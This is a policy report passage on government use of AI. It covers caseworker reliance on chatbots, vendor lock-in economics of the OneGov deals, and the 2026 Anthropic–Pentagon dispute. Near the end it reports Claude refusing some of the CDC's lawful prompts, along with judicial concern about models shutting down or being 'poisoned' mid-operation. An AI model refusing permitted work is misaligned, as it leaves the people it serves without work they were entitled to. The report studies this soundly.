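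The adjudicators worked in conditions that are rare in welfare offices. The researchers had watched staff at work before choosing what to build, managers had picked the participants, and the participants had no backlog to clear. Reviewers preferred even the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the ones the department had sent when it first handled the claims. The trial suggests that experienced people with time will correct a language model, but the offices that most want to buy one are usually short of experienced staff and time.

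### Does missing information cause the reliance?

Researchers have shown that frontline workers often know little about their tools, and the Los Angeles experiment showed that wrong advice makes their answers less accurate. The lack of information may explain the misplaced trust, but this is an inference, because Gosciak and colleagues varied the chatbot's accuracy without comparing workers who were told how accurate it was with workers who were not.

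Other explanations fit the results about as well. Caseworkers who get half the answers right on their own may sensibly defer to a chatbot, even one they know is mediocre. Caseworkers who are tired or not paying attention may accept whatever is on the screen. In either case, telling them the chatbot's error rate would not change much.

Some evidence supports the information account. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gained from an AI tool only when they had an accurate idea of how well it performed. They suggest telling workers the chatbot's overall accuracy and showing the exact policy text behind each suggestion so workers can verify it. But they also cite studies in which warnings had limited effect and may have reduced trust in correct advice, and they note that checking a citation takes time.

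Public tests could supply some of the missing numbers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, has built a benchmark of 459 questions about SNAP, with marking guides that policy experts checked. A benefits officer could use its scores only if she knew which model her tool uses. The county could also test whether knowing how its own summariser performs helps caseworkers catch its omissions. It could tell half of its eighty caseworkers what the fifty-file test found, tell the rest nothing, plant omissions in some summaries of old files, and count how many each group caught.

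### Notes of conversations

AI note-taking tools record or listen to a home visit, transcribe what people said and draft the case note, so errors can enter when the record is first made. A caseworker who doubts a summary of written notes can go back to the originals. To check a drafted note, she has the recording, if the agency keeps it, and her own memory, which is weaker after the fourth visit of the day. If the agency deletes recordings to protect families' privacy, nobody can later check the note against what the family said.

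The studies of AI note-taking that Magesh and colleagues review come from medicine. In one, AI-written notes of consultations were longer than doctors' own and often better, but they were prone to factual errors and did not clearly save time. Other studies found that doctors spent less time on documentation, with mixed effects on burnout and overall efficiency. Social work may be harder than medicine for these tools, since much of a case note is a judgement about what a conversation meant. When Moon and colleagues used a language model to analyse child welfare notes, it could detect signs of progress on a family's plan but missed turns in a case that called for a social worker's judgement.

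Caseworkers still have reasons to want help with their records. Moon and colleagues cite design sessions in which homelessness caseworkers saw value in tools that could summarise their notes. Nava has built a tool that summarises calls with clients so that caseworkers don't have to take notes, but it was still a proof of concept in December 2025. Any time saved would be worth having if workers used some of it to check the draft while they still remembered the visit.

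### Cases that never reach the worker

A worker who can correct a bad page still cannot correct a list that leaves someone off. Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students are likely to drop out, and send those students' names to advisers. *Fairness Theatre* tests what a college can do about unfair predictions when the supplier controls the model. Its evidence comes from one public college in Ontario, and the model is a conventional statistical one, not a language model.

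The researchers could not experiment on the supplier's system, so they trained a replica on the college's records of 168,550 students. They treated the replica as closed and applied six published methods for making predictions fairer that don't need access to the model itself. The college counted students as successful if they finished their programme in the time allowed. The worst error for an adviser is a wrong prediction that a student will succeed, because nobody contacts that student.

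Before any correction, the replica missed 56 per cent of the women and 41 per cent of the men who went on to fail, leave or transfer. One correction method brought the two sexes closer together on a standard measure of fairness, but it did so by marking many more students as safe, and it missed 84 per cent of these women and 73 per cent of these men. A manager looking at the fairness measure would have seen an improvement, while advisers would not have been alerted to most of the students who needed them. Another method evened out the groups by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have about a hundred students to contact in the first weeks of term.

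Two correction methods widened the gap between international and domestic students. The replica already predicted success for 92 per cent of international students and 76 per cent of domestic ones. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so the corrections moved still more of them off the advisers' lists.

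*Fairness Theatre* attributes much of this to procurement, which leaves a college able to adjust only the output. The experiment supports only part of this claim. The researchers did not compare their results with what a college could have achieved with full access to the model, and some of the trade-offs are mathematically unavoidable when groups succeed at different rates. Despite the supplier's secrecy, a college analyst could have found the misdirected corrections by counting, as the researchers did, because a college holds the scores, the students' groups and, later, their results. The advisers could not have found them from their own lists, because the students concerned were not on them.

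## Low entry prices and the cost of leaving

If a college's early warning system misses the students who most need help, the college can ask the supplier for a better model and look elsewhere if the supplier refuses. How seriously the supplier takes the request depends partly on how hard it would be for the college to leave. The same is true for a welfare office that is unhappy with the summaries its model produces.

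### What an agency would have to redo

A hypothetical agency with 1,000 staff has used a commercial language model for a year to draft letters, search its policy manuals and summarise files. The table lists the work it would have to redo if it changed supplier, with invented costs.

| What the agency would have to redo | What it depends on | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Staff habits (four hours per employee at 50 dollars an hour) | Mostly the software's screens, partly the model | 200,000 |
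| Connections to case records and other systems | The software | 70,000 |
| Security approval | The software and the cloud that runs it | 50,000 |
| Prompts, workflows and tests | Mostly the model | 40,000 |
| Conversion of saved summaries and chat histories | The software | 30,000 |
| Cloud contract (unused credit, charges for moving data out) | The cloud company | 10,000 |
| Total | | 400,000 |

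A prompt is the instruction sent to the model along with the text. A prompt that gets one tidy page from one model may get two rambling pages from another, and somebody then has to rewrite it and run the test files again. Fine-tuning is worse, because the extra training does not carry over to another developer's model and the agency would have to pay for it again.

Most of the other costs of leaving a developer come from the software around the model. If a case-management firm can replace one developer's model with another's without changing the interface, its customers keep their habits, their connections to other systems and usually their security approval. An agency that buys a chatbot directly from a developer gets the interface, the saved files and the model from one company, and it loses all three when it leaves.

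### How a free year can turn into a surcharge

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how a supplier can charge more than a newcomer could once its customers would have to pay to switch products. Suppliers know this, so they compete for customers early with introductory offers and price wars. A very cheap first year is therefore normal in such a market, and it gives the buyer some of the supplier's later profit up front. Farrell and Klemperer add that this competition can serve buyers as well as competition between compatible products does, and can even be fiercer.

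Whether a particular agency comes out ahead is a matter of arithmetic. Let N be the number of staff, p the price per head that a rival charges each year, m the number of paid years after a free one, and S the total switching cost. At renewal the agency can stay, or it can pay S once and buy from the rival at p. Its current supplier can therefore charge up to

p + S / (N × m)

per head each year before leaving becomes cheaper. The table applies this to 1,000 staff, a rival price of 300 dollars, and a free year followed by two paid ones. Buying from the rival for all three years would cost 900,000 dollars.

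| Switching cost S | Highest renewal price per head | Cost of the three years | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 350 | 700,000 | 200,000 cheaper |
| 300,000 | 450 | 900,000 | The same |
| 400,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 dearer |

Staying costs m × N × p + S over the whole period, while the rival would have cost (m + 1) × N × p. The free year therefore saves N × p − S, so the offer saves money only if S is less than the first-year discount of N × p, here 300,000 dollars. That is 300 dollars per employee, or six hours of each employee's time at 50 dollars an hour.

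The calculation assumes that the two tools are equally good, the rival keeps its price at 300 dollars, nobody agreed on a renewal price in advance, and the supplier knows S and demands all of it. It also leaves out interest. The least realistic assumption is probably that the rival would never add a surcharge of its own, since it could do so once staff had formed habits around its product too.

An agency that considers only its current contract may pay the 400,000-dollar surcharge at the first renewal and again at the next, because leaving has not become any easier. If it looked further ahead, it would pay the switching cost S once and leave.

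Small agencies do worse because connecting a tool to a records system costs much the same for eighty users as for a thousand, while retraining costs grow with the number of staff. If everything in the table of switching costs except staff habits came to 200,000 dollars for any agency, the county office with its eighty caseworkers would pay 2,700 dollars a head to switch. Only agencies with more than 2,000 staff would then gain from the free year. A small office usually has simpler systems, so the real difference between small and large agencies is smaller.

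Farrell and Klemperer's account treats the buyer as a single party weighing the discount against the later price. In a public agency, the manager who accepts a free year may have changed jobs by the time the contract is renewed, and the renewal then comes out of someone else's budget.

### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025 the US government accepted three offers much like the one in the example, through GSA's OneGov programme. GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for one dollar, with training for staff and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. Google undercut both, and GSA announced Gemini at 47 cents an agency. (GSA later listed OpenAI's price as one dollar per user, which for a department of 50,000 people is 50,000 dollars. That is still next to nothing.)

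Other suppliers followed. In the spring of 2026, GSA's public list of agreements, *OneGov IT*, included xAI's Grok at 42 cents an organisation, Perplexity at 25 cents an agency, and Microsoft's Copilot free for the first year. Amazon also offered up to a billion dollars in cloud credits across the civilian agencies, and xAI offered engineers to help with integration. In the model, such help lets a supplier go below a price of zero. It is useful to agencies, but it also connects the tool more closely to their systems, which raises S.

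FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, which gave about 3.4 million people access. GSA credits the AI agreements with savings of about 1.4 billion dollars for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or 400 dollars per employee. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, an agency gained from the offer as long as leaving would cost it less than 400 dollars per employee. The real gain is smaller, because agencies would never have bought a licence for many of those employees. OpenAI counts just over a million government users, including state and local staff.

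Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who welcomed parts of GSA's contract clause, thinks the government loses its bargaining power through the deals. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that a nominal price makes a purchase sound exciting and low-risk, while the real costs come later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Federal purchasing rules require officials to guard against buying-in, in which a company sells below cost and hopes to recover the loss on later contracts.

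Her argument rests on habit rather than technical barriers. She accepts that the deals may not tie an agency to one product in the traditional sense, but she thinks most people stay with what they have because migrating is such a pain. At a webinar in August she said that she would weep if someone told her to destroy her own Claude account, with her projects in it. Taking a tool away may not stop people using it. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned.

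Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, raises a different objection, that the deals concentrate power in a few companies regardless of price. One breach at OpenAI or Anthropic could expose records from many agencies at once. That risk would remain even if the renewal price were fair, so calculating switching costs doesn't address it.

Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's buying service, said the government acted because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, and because buying separately had wasted the government's buying power. GSA denies on its website that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies still choose their own products and must follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes.

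An agency that tried this calculation in August 2025 would have lacked the most important number, the renewal price. A year later, weeks before the offers expired, the reseller's page for Gemini still said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and its page for Claude gave just the expiry date. Greg Barbaccia, the outgoing federal chief information officer, expected suppliers to base renewal prices on how much each agency had used the tool. He considered this a step forward because the government would see the usage figures. Suppliers can also use those figures to identify which agencies have come to rely on them, which is the information they need to estimate S in the model.

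### The protest

Ask Sage, which sells AI tools to government, tried to stop the deals by filing protests with GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. The company argued that the agreements broke the pricing rules for commercial products, avoided competition, failed federal security requirements, risked lock-in and contradicted GSA's own strategy (Washington Technology, *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*, 2025).

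GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in December 2025 without considering any of this. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that the dismissal was based on how GSA made the purchases. GSA had changed an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that already listed the two developers' products, instead of signing new contracts with the developers. GAO treats such changes as contract administration, which is outside its authority over protests. Ask Sage's products were on the same Carahsoft contract, so it was a subcontractor and not a possible bidder, and GAO generally does not let subcontractors challenge such a change.

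The decisions therefore leave open whether the prices were lawful. They also suggest that such deals are hard to challenge, because protests usually come from losing bidders and a change to a reseller's contract has none. Ask Sage had a stake in the outcome, since it could hardly sell a product against one that cost a dollar. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said the agreements would squander billions, a prediction that the first renewals have not tested.

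### What renewal brought

| Developer | Offer from August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 dollar for one year | From 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, half price on tokens, no minimum |
| Anthropic | 1 dollar for one year, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40 per cent off tokens, no minimum |
| Google | 47 cents for one year | The same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

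OpenAI reached an agreement first. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that the company also waived a licence fee of 15 dollars a month per user and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments. The county could buy ChatGPT on these terms, but that would not change the price of the summariser in its case-management software. Anthropic followed at the end of October, and in November Google extended its old price for a few more months (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

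An agency now pays by the amount of text it processes rather than the number of people with access. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester, which think this makes costs harder to predict. Gartner blames suppliers' lack of openness about how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester points out that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill. A welfare office that summarises every file each time the file changes hands would be a heavy user.

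These terms are better than one would expect from Tillipman's argument. A developer that the government could not do without would hardly offer half price for 27 months with no minimum order. Charging every agency the same rate probably helped, because a developer then cannot charge the most dependent agencies extra without also charging the others extra, and those might leave. But the discounts apply to a list price that the developer sets, and OpenAI says its deal extends access to some 23 million people, so it may still be trying to win customers. The end of 2028 will be a better test of Tillipman's argument.

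The best evidence for Tillipman's view comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, the department published a notice that it intended to buy Claude without competition until it could hold a competitive procurement. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The department listed its needs as chat, drafting, summarisation, data analysis and some administrative controls.

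Several companies sell products that do those things. On the day of the notice, ChatGPT was available at half price and Gemini still cost 47 cents per agency. Staff may have thought Claude was better, but the department based its case on continuity, which amounts to saying that leaving would cost too much. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence, and said that if switching was too painful or expensive, the department had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. Ten months of use had been enough to create that dependence. The notice came eight days before GSA announced Anthropic's new terms. If GSA and Anthropic were still negotiating the price, the department had just told Anthropic that a large customer would not leave.

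The department has limited its interim purchase and plans to choose several suppliers by competition afterwards. One of its agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, had begun to move its chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the administration banned Anthropic across the government. An agency can evidently leave a supplier when it has no choice, but this move is little evidence of how much leaving costs.

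### Microsoft's free upgrade

The AI deals resemble an offer that Microsoft made a few years earlier. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration asked large technology companies to help strengthen the government's defences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged 150 million dollars in technical services, and the company offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Dudley, who covered the episode for ProPublica, compares it to the OneGov agreements. In *Three Times the US Government Already Failed at Tech*, Batycka summarizes Dudley's warning that free or cheap deals eventually lock agencies in.

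The comparison fits some products better than others. Security software watches every account and device in an office, so an agency that replaces it must run two systems side by side for a while or risk a gap in its protection, whereas staff can start using a rival chatbot the same day. The precedent is a closer match for Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's office programs. GSA lists the free first year of Copilot alongside a 70 per cent discount for agencies that move from Microsoft's G3 package to the more expensive G5. An agency that accepts both could drop Copilot fairly easily a year later, but would find it much harder to return to the cheaper package if its security staff had come to depend on G5.

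### Competition among developers

The strongest argument against the fear of lock-in is that agencies can choose among many similar products. Six companies were offering federal agencies an AI assistant for a dollar or less for the first year, and the three largest developers were still competing on price when the offers ran out. Agencies can also use several models at once. The health department used both Claude and Gemini in 2026, and Perplexity's product runs on several developers' models. An office whose staff already know two tools needs less retraining if it drops one.

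The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, according to an October 2026 McKinsey report summarised in Blake's *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (2026). Total bills have still risen because people use the models more, and because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chatbot uses to answer a simple question. McKinsey advises agencies to budget for unsubsidised prices and set firm spending limits.

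Falling prices reduce lock-in less than one might expect. Suppose the rival in the worked example cut its price from 300 dollars a head to 30, while S stayed at 400,000. The current supplier could still add 200 dollars a head, so it could charge 230, nearly eight times its rival's price. The free year would have saved only 30,000 dollars. To get the benefit of falling prices, an agency needs to be able to move to a supplier that has cut them, or to have a contract that requires its own supplier to match the cut.

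All the developers could also raise their prices. Blake writes that the major providers lose money on every query and that current prices may have to go up substantially. If they did, agencies would pay more even if switching were free, because rivals' prices would have risen too. Agencies would then be dependent without being locked in, and competition between developers who all face the same costs would not change that. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid the price rises but would have to maintain the machines.

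Competition between developers does not always benefit the agency. A county, for example, may deal with a case-management firm rather than a developer, and few firms sell software that can hold child protection files. If six developers compete, the firm can choose between their models, but the county still has few firms to choose from.

### Making it cheaper to leave

The simplest protection is to set the renewal price in the first contract. If the agency with 1,000 staff had fixed its later price at 300 dollars before it accepted the free year, it would have paid 600,000 dollars over the three years, whatever the size of S. An agency has the most bargaining power before its staff start using the tool. A developer may refuse to promise a price two years ahead because its own costs change so fast, but it could promise a fixed discount or the best price it gives any similar customer.

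OpenAI's new agreement has some of these features. According to GSA's own summary, cited in Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), the agreement gives the government the most favourable pricing, requires OpenAI to report usage and savings to GSA, and includes a review after one year. The usage reports are valuable because the company that runs a service sees every request, so without them the buyer would negotiate the next contract knowing less than the seller.

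Portability means that a customer can take its data and settings away in a form that another product can read. GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 covered it, as Lawfare noted. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, counted weak exit rights and unchecked dependence on suppliers among the real gaps that the draft addressed, though she thought the clause tried to do too much. In the worked example, a right to export saved summaries and chat histories in a plain format would remove the 30,000 dollars for conversion. S would fall to 370,000 dollars, still above the 300,000 at which the free year stops paying off. The agency's largest cost is its employees' time, which an export clause can't recover.

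A shared gateway also makes it easier to leave a developer. GSA built the USAi platform so that federal employees could use models from several developers in one place. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on its AI architecture, says the platform spares agencies the months they would otherwise spend on security approval, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). GSA also does the buying and testing.

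If the agency in the example reached its models through such a gateway, its screens, connections and approval would stay the same when it changed developer. The change might cost a total of 90,000 dollars, for new prompts and tests and one hour of retraining per employee instead of four. Leaving the gateway would still cost about the full 400,000 dollars. USAi was free when it opened in August 2025, but a year later GSA began to charge a platform fee plus the cost of use (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Agencies that had built their work around USAi had no more say over the new price than a private company's customers would have had, even though a government platform has no shareholders.

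### Moving between cloud companies

Most language models run in the data centres of a few cloud companies, and nearly all British public bodies already buy from those companies. An agency that changes developer may therefore stay with the same cloud company, and one that wants to leave its cloud company may find that its model or its case software runs nowhere else.

Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers an egress fee for moving data out. Under their OneGov agreements, Microsoft waives this fee, Google halves it, and Oracle does not charge it for cloud migrations. These concessions can end when the agreements expire.

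The European Union has made the concession a right. The switching rules in its Data Act took effect in September 2025. They let a customer leave a cloud service with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. The rules cover software supplied over the internet as well as rented computers, so a European council could use them against a case-management firm. They do not require a developer to make its model behave like a competitor's.

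Britain has moved more slowly on the fees for leaving a cloud provider. Its Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. It recommended that its digital markets unit investigate the two companies, and did not ban the fees. The low switching rate is consistent with lock-in, but customers may also stay because they are satisfied.

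Egress fees are probably a minor obstacle for a welfare office, because text takes up little space. Ten million case notes of 3,000 characters each come to about 30 gigabytes. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price, moving them out would cost less than three dollars. The office would spend far more on matching the old system's fields to the new one's so that each record ended up in the right family's file.

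## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models at once, whereas an agency that plans its own departure from a supplier can spread the work over months. The order followed months of negotiation between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, over two things the company did not want its Claude models to do. The two sides then fought in court, which produced an unusually full record of what each could force on the other and how agencies removed Claude.

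### The two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The defence department raised no security concern about these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed one of its four prototype agreements for AI with the company.

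Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms. After delivering the model to the department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude to sift through Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that fire without a human decision. He offered more than once to help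 the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. This second threat implied that Claude was too valuable to lose, although the first implied that it was too dangerous to use. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

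### How agencies removed Claude

Trump posted his order on social media the next afternoon. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Defense Department and others like it had six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also expected Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months.

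| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 28 February |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude and told staff to look for alternatives | By 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until further guidance | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Claude | Within a week |
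| Defense Department | Ordered its removal from all systems and networks | Within 180 days |

The speed suggests that in most civilian offices Claude was a chatbot that staff used alongside their main systems. Blocking a chatbot takes an afternoon. It is harder to tell how the ban affected agencies' work, because Judge Lin's account consists of orders to stop, with almost nothing about what staff did instead. It mentions no effect on patients or on people claiming benefits. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, was among the agencies Anthropic sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. It was not among the fourteen that Lin named as having acted on the orders.

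On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. In October, seven months after its instruction to staff, the department issued a notice about buying Claude without competition.

Contractors did some of the switching. One company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen "workflows thrown into disarray", because work done with Claude was already part of products they sold to the government.

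Claude was hardest to replace at the Defense Department. It was the first model of its kind on classified networks, and it ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to plan strikes. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets for the campaign in Iran at the time of the dispute. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

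To replace a model there, the new developer needs clearance to work on classified projects, the cloud company and the department have to test the model, and the contractor has to make it work inside its own software. The 180 days ran out around the start of September. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, although it was using OpenAI's models more widely. The news reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they are good evidence that the work was hard to begin but weak evidence that it was unfinished in October.

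### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal, negotiated in a few days, "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said that its contract contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. After a public backlash, Altman announced changes on 2 March. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, so the table compares what is known of the two positions.

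| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and the department's own directive |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic, under the terms it sought | Mostly the department |
| Control of the running model | None after delivery | OpenAI runs it in the cloud, behind filters it can change |

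Tillipman thinks the main difference is who decides what the words mean. If an intelligence analyst asked a model to search foreign messages and the results included hundreds of Americans, the department could say it had not surveilled them intentionally. OpenAI would have trouble proving otherwise because the published terms do not define domestic surveillance.

OpenAI has more practical control than its contract language suggests, though. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman writes that the company claims "full discretion" over its safety filters and can use them to check whether the Pentagon has crossed its limits. OpenAI can apparently see how the Pentagon uses its model, which Anthropic could not do before the Pentagon broke with it. If a filter blocks a lawful request, nobody outside the deal can tell whether the Pentagon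 may demand the filter's removal.

The department may not tolerate such filters for long. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days and to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Altman told his staff that the government might accept OpenAI's filters because its models were good, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

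### Whether a supplier may restrict a lawful use

According to Tillipman, suppliers routinely restrict how governments use their products, and the law leaves the extent of those restrictions largely to the purchasing route and the contract. When an agency buys a commercial product on ordinary terms, the supplier's usage policy applies unless the supplier agrees to broader rights. When a language model is added to existing software, the terms of the larger agreement apply, and the agency has to reopen that whole agreement to change them. Agencies that order through a GSA schedule generally get the terms GSA negotiated. Under the ordinary rules, a full negotiation gives an agency the most room to set its own terms, but it is slow. The Defense Department's prototype agreements left all the usage terms to negotiation.

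Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore unusual in subject but not in legal form. GSA has since weakened the default for civilian agencies with a contract clause, mandatory since October, that overrides click-through terms. In its March draft, GSA also proposed to stop AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's policies.

Restrictions are also hard to enforce against a government. An agency can end an ordinary federal contract whenever it suits the government. A supplier that believes the agency has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. That procedure does not apply to prototype agreements unless the two sides include it. A company that discovered forbidden surveillance might win its case years after the surveillance took place.

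The Pentagon's argument is about who should make such decisions, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with him, said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". He also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to agree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

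Anthropic argues that a use of AI can be lawful simply because legislators have not considered it. If no law deals with AI that can assemble a picture of millions of people's lives, a promise to obey the law does not protect them from it. The developer also knows better than most customers where its model fails. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed the latter claim because an Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude when talking to a contractor. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

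The two sides agreed on more than the insults on social media suggested. Thayer writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Hegseth could have refused Anthropic's conditions and bought from someone else, much as Amodei had proposed. The two sides still disagreed about whether he could also punish the company for insisting on its conditions.

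Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance and killing, rather than either party, because a contract binds only those who sign it and they can change it privately. OpenAI's deal supports her argument. Its wording on the surveillance of Americans changed within three days, after users and employees complained, and the public learned of the new text from Altman's account on X.

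### Two courts, two answers

The department had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue twice. In California, Lin first suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the first label, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a military system. She thought this covered hidden attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms.

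The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael told the court in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it had no access to models it had delivered, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin also pointed to an email from 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

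The federal appeals court in Washington heard the second case, under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

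On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude's presence in the department's systems was a risk covered by the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas referred to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

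The one documented case of something similar occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The episode shows that a developer's caution can get in the way of a public body's lawful work. It is weaker support for the label, because the military had a different version and deleting two clauses from a contract would not change what a model has learned to refuse.

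CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might get them that label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

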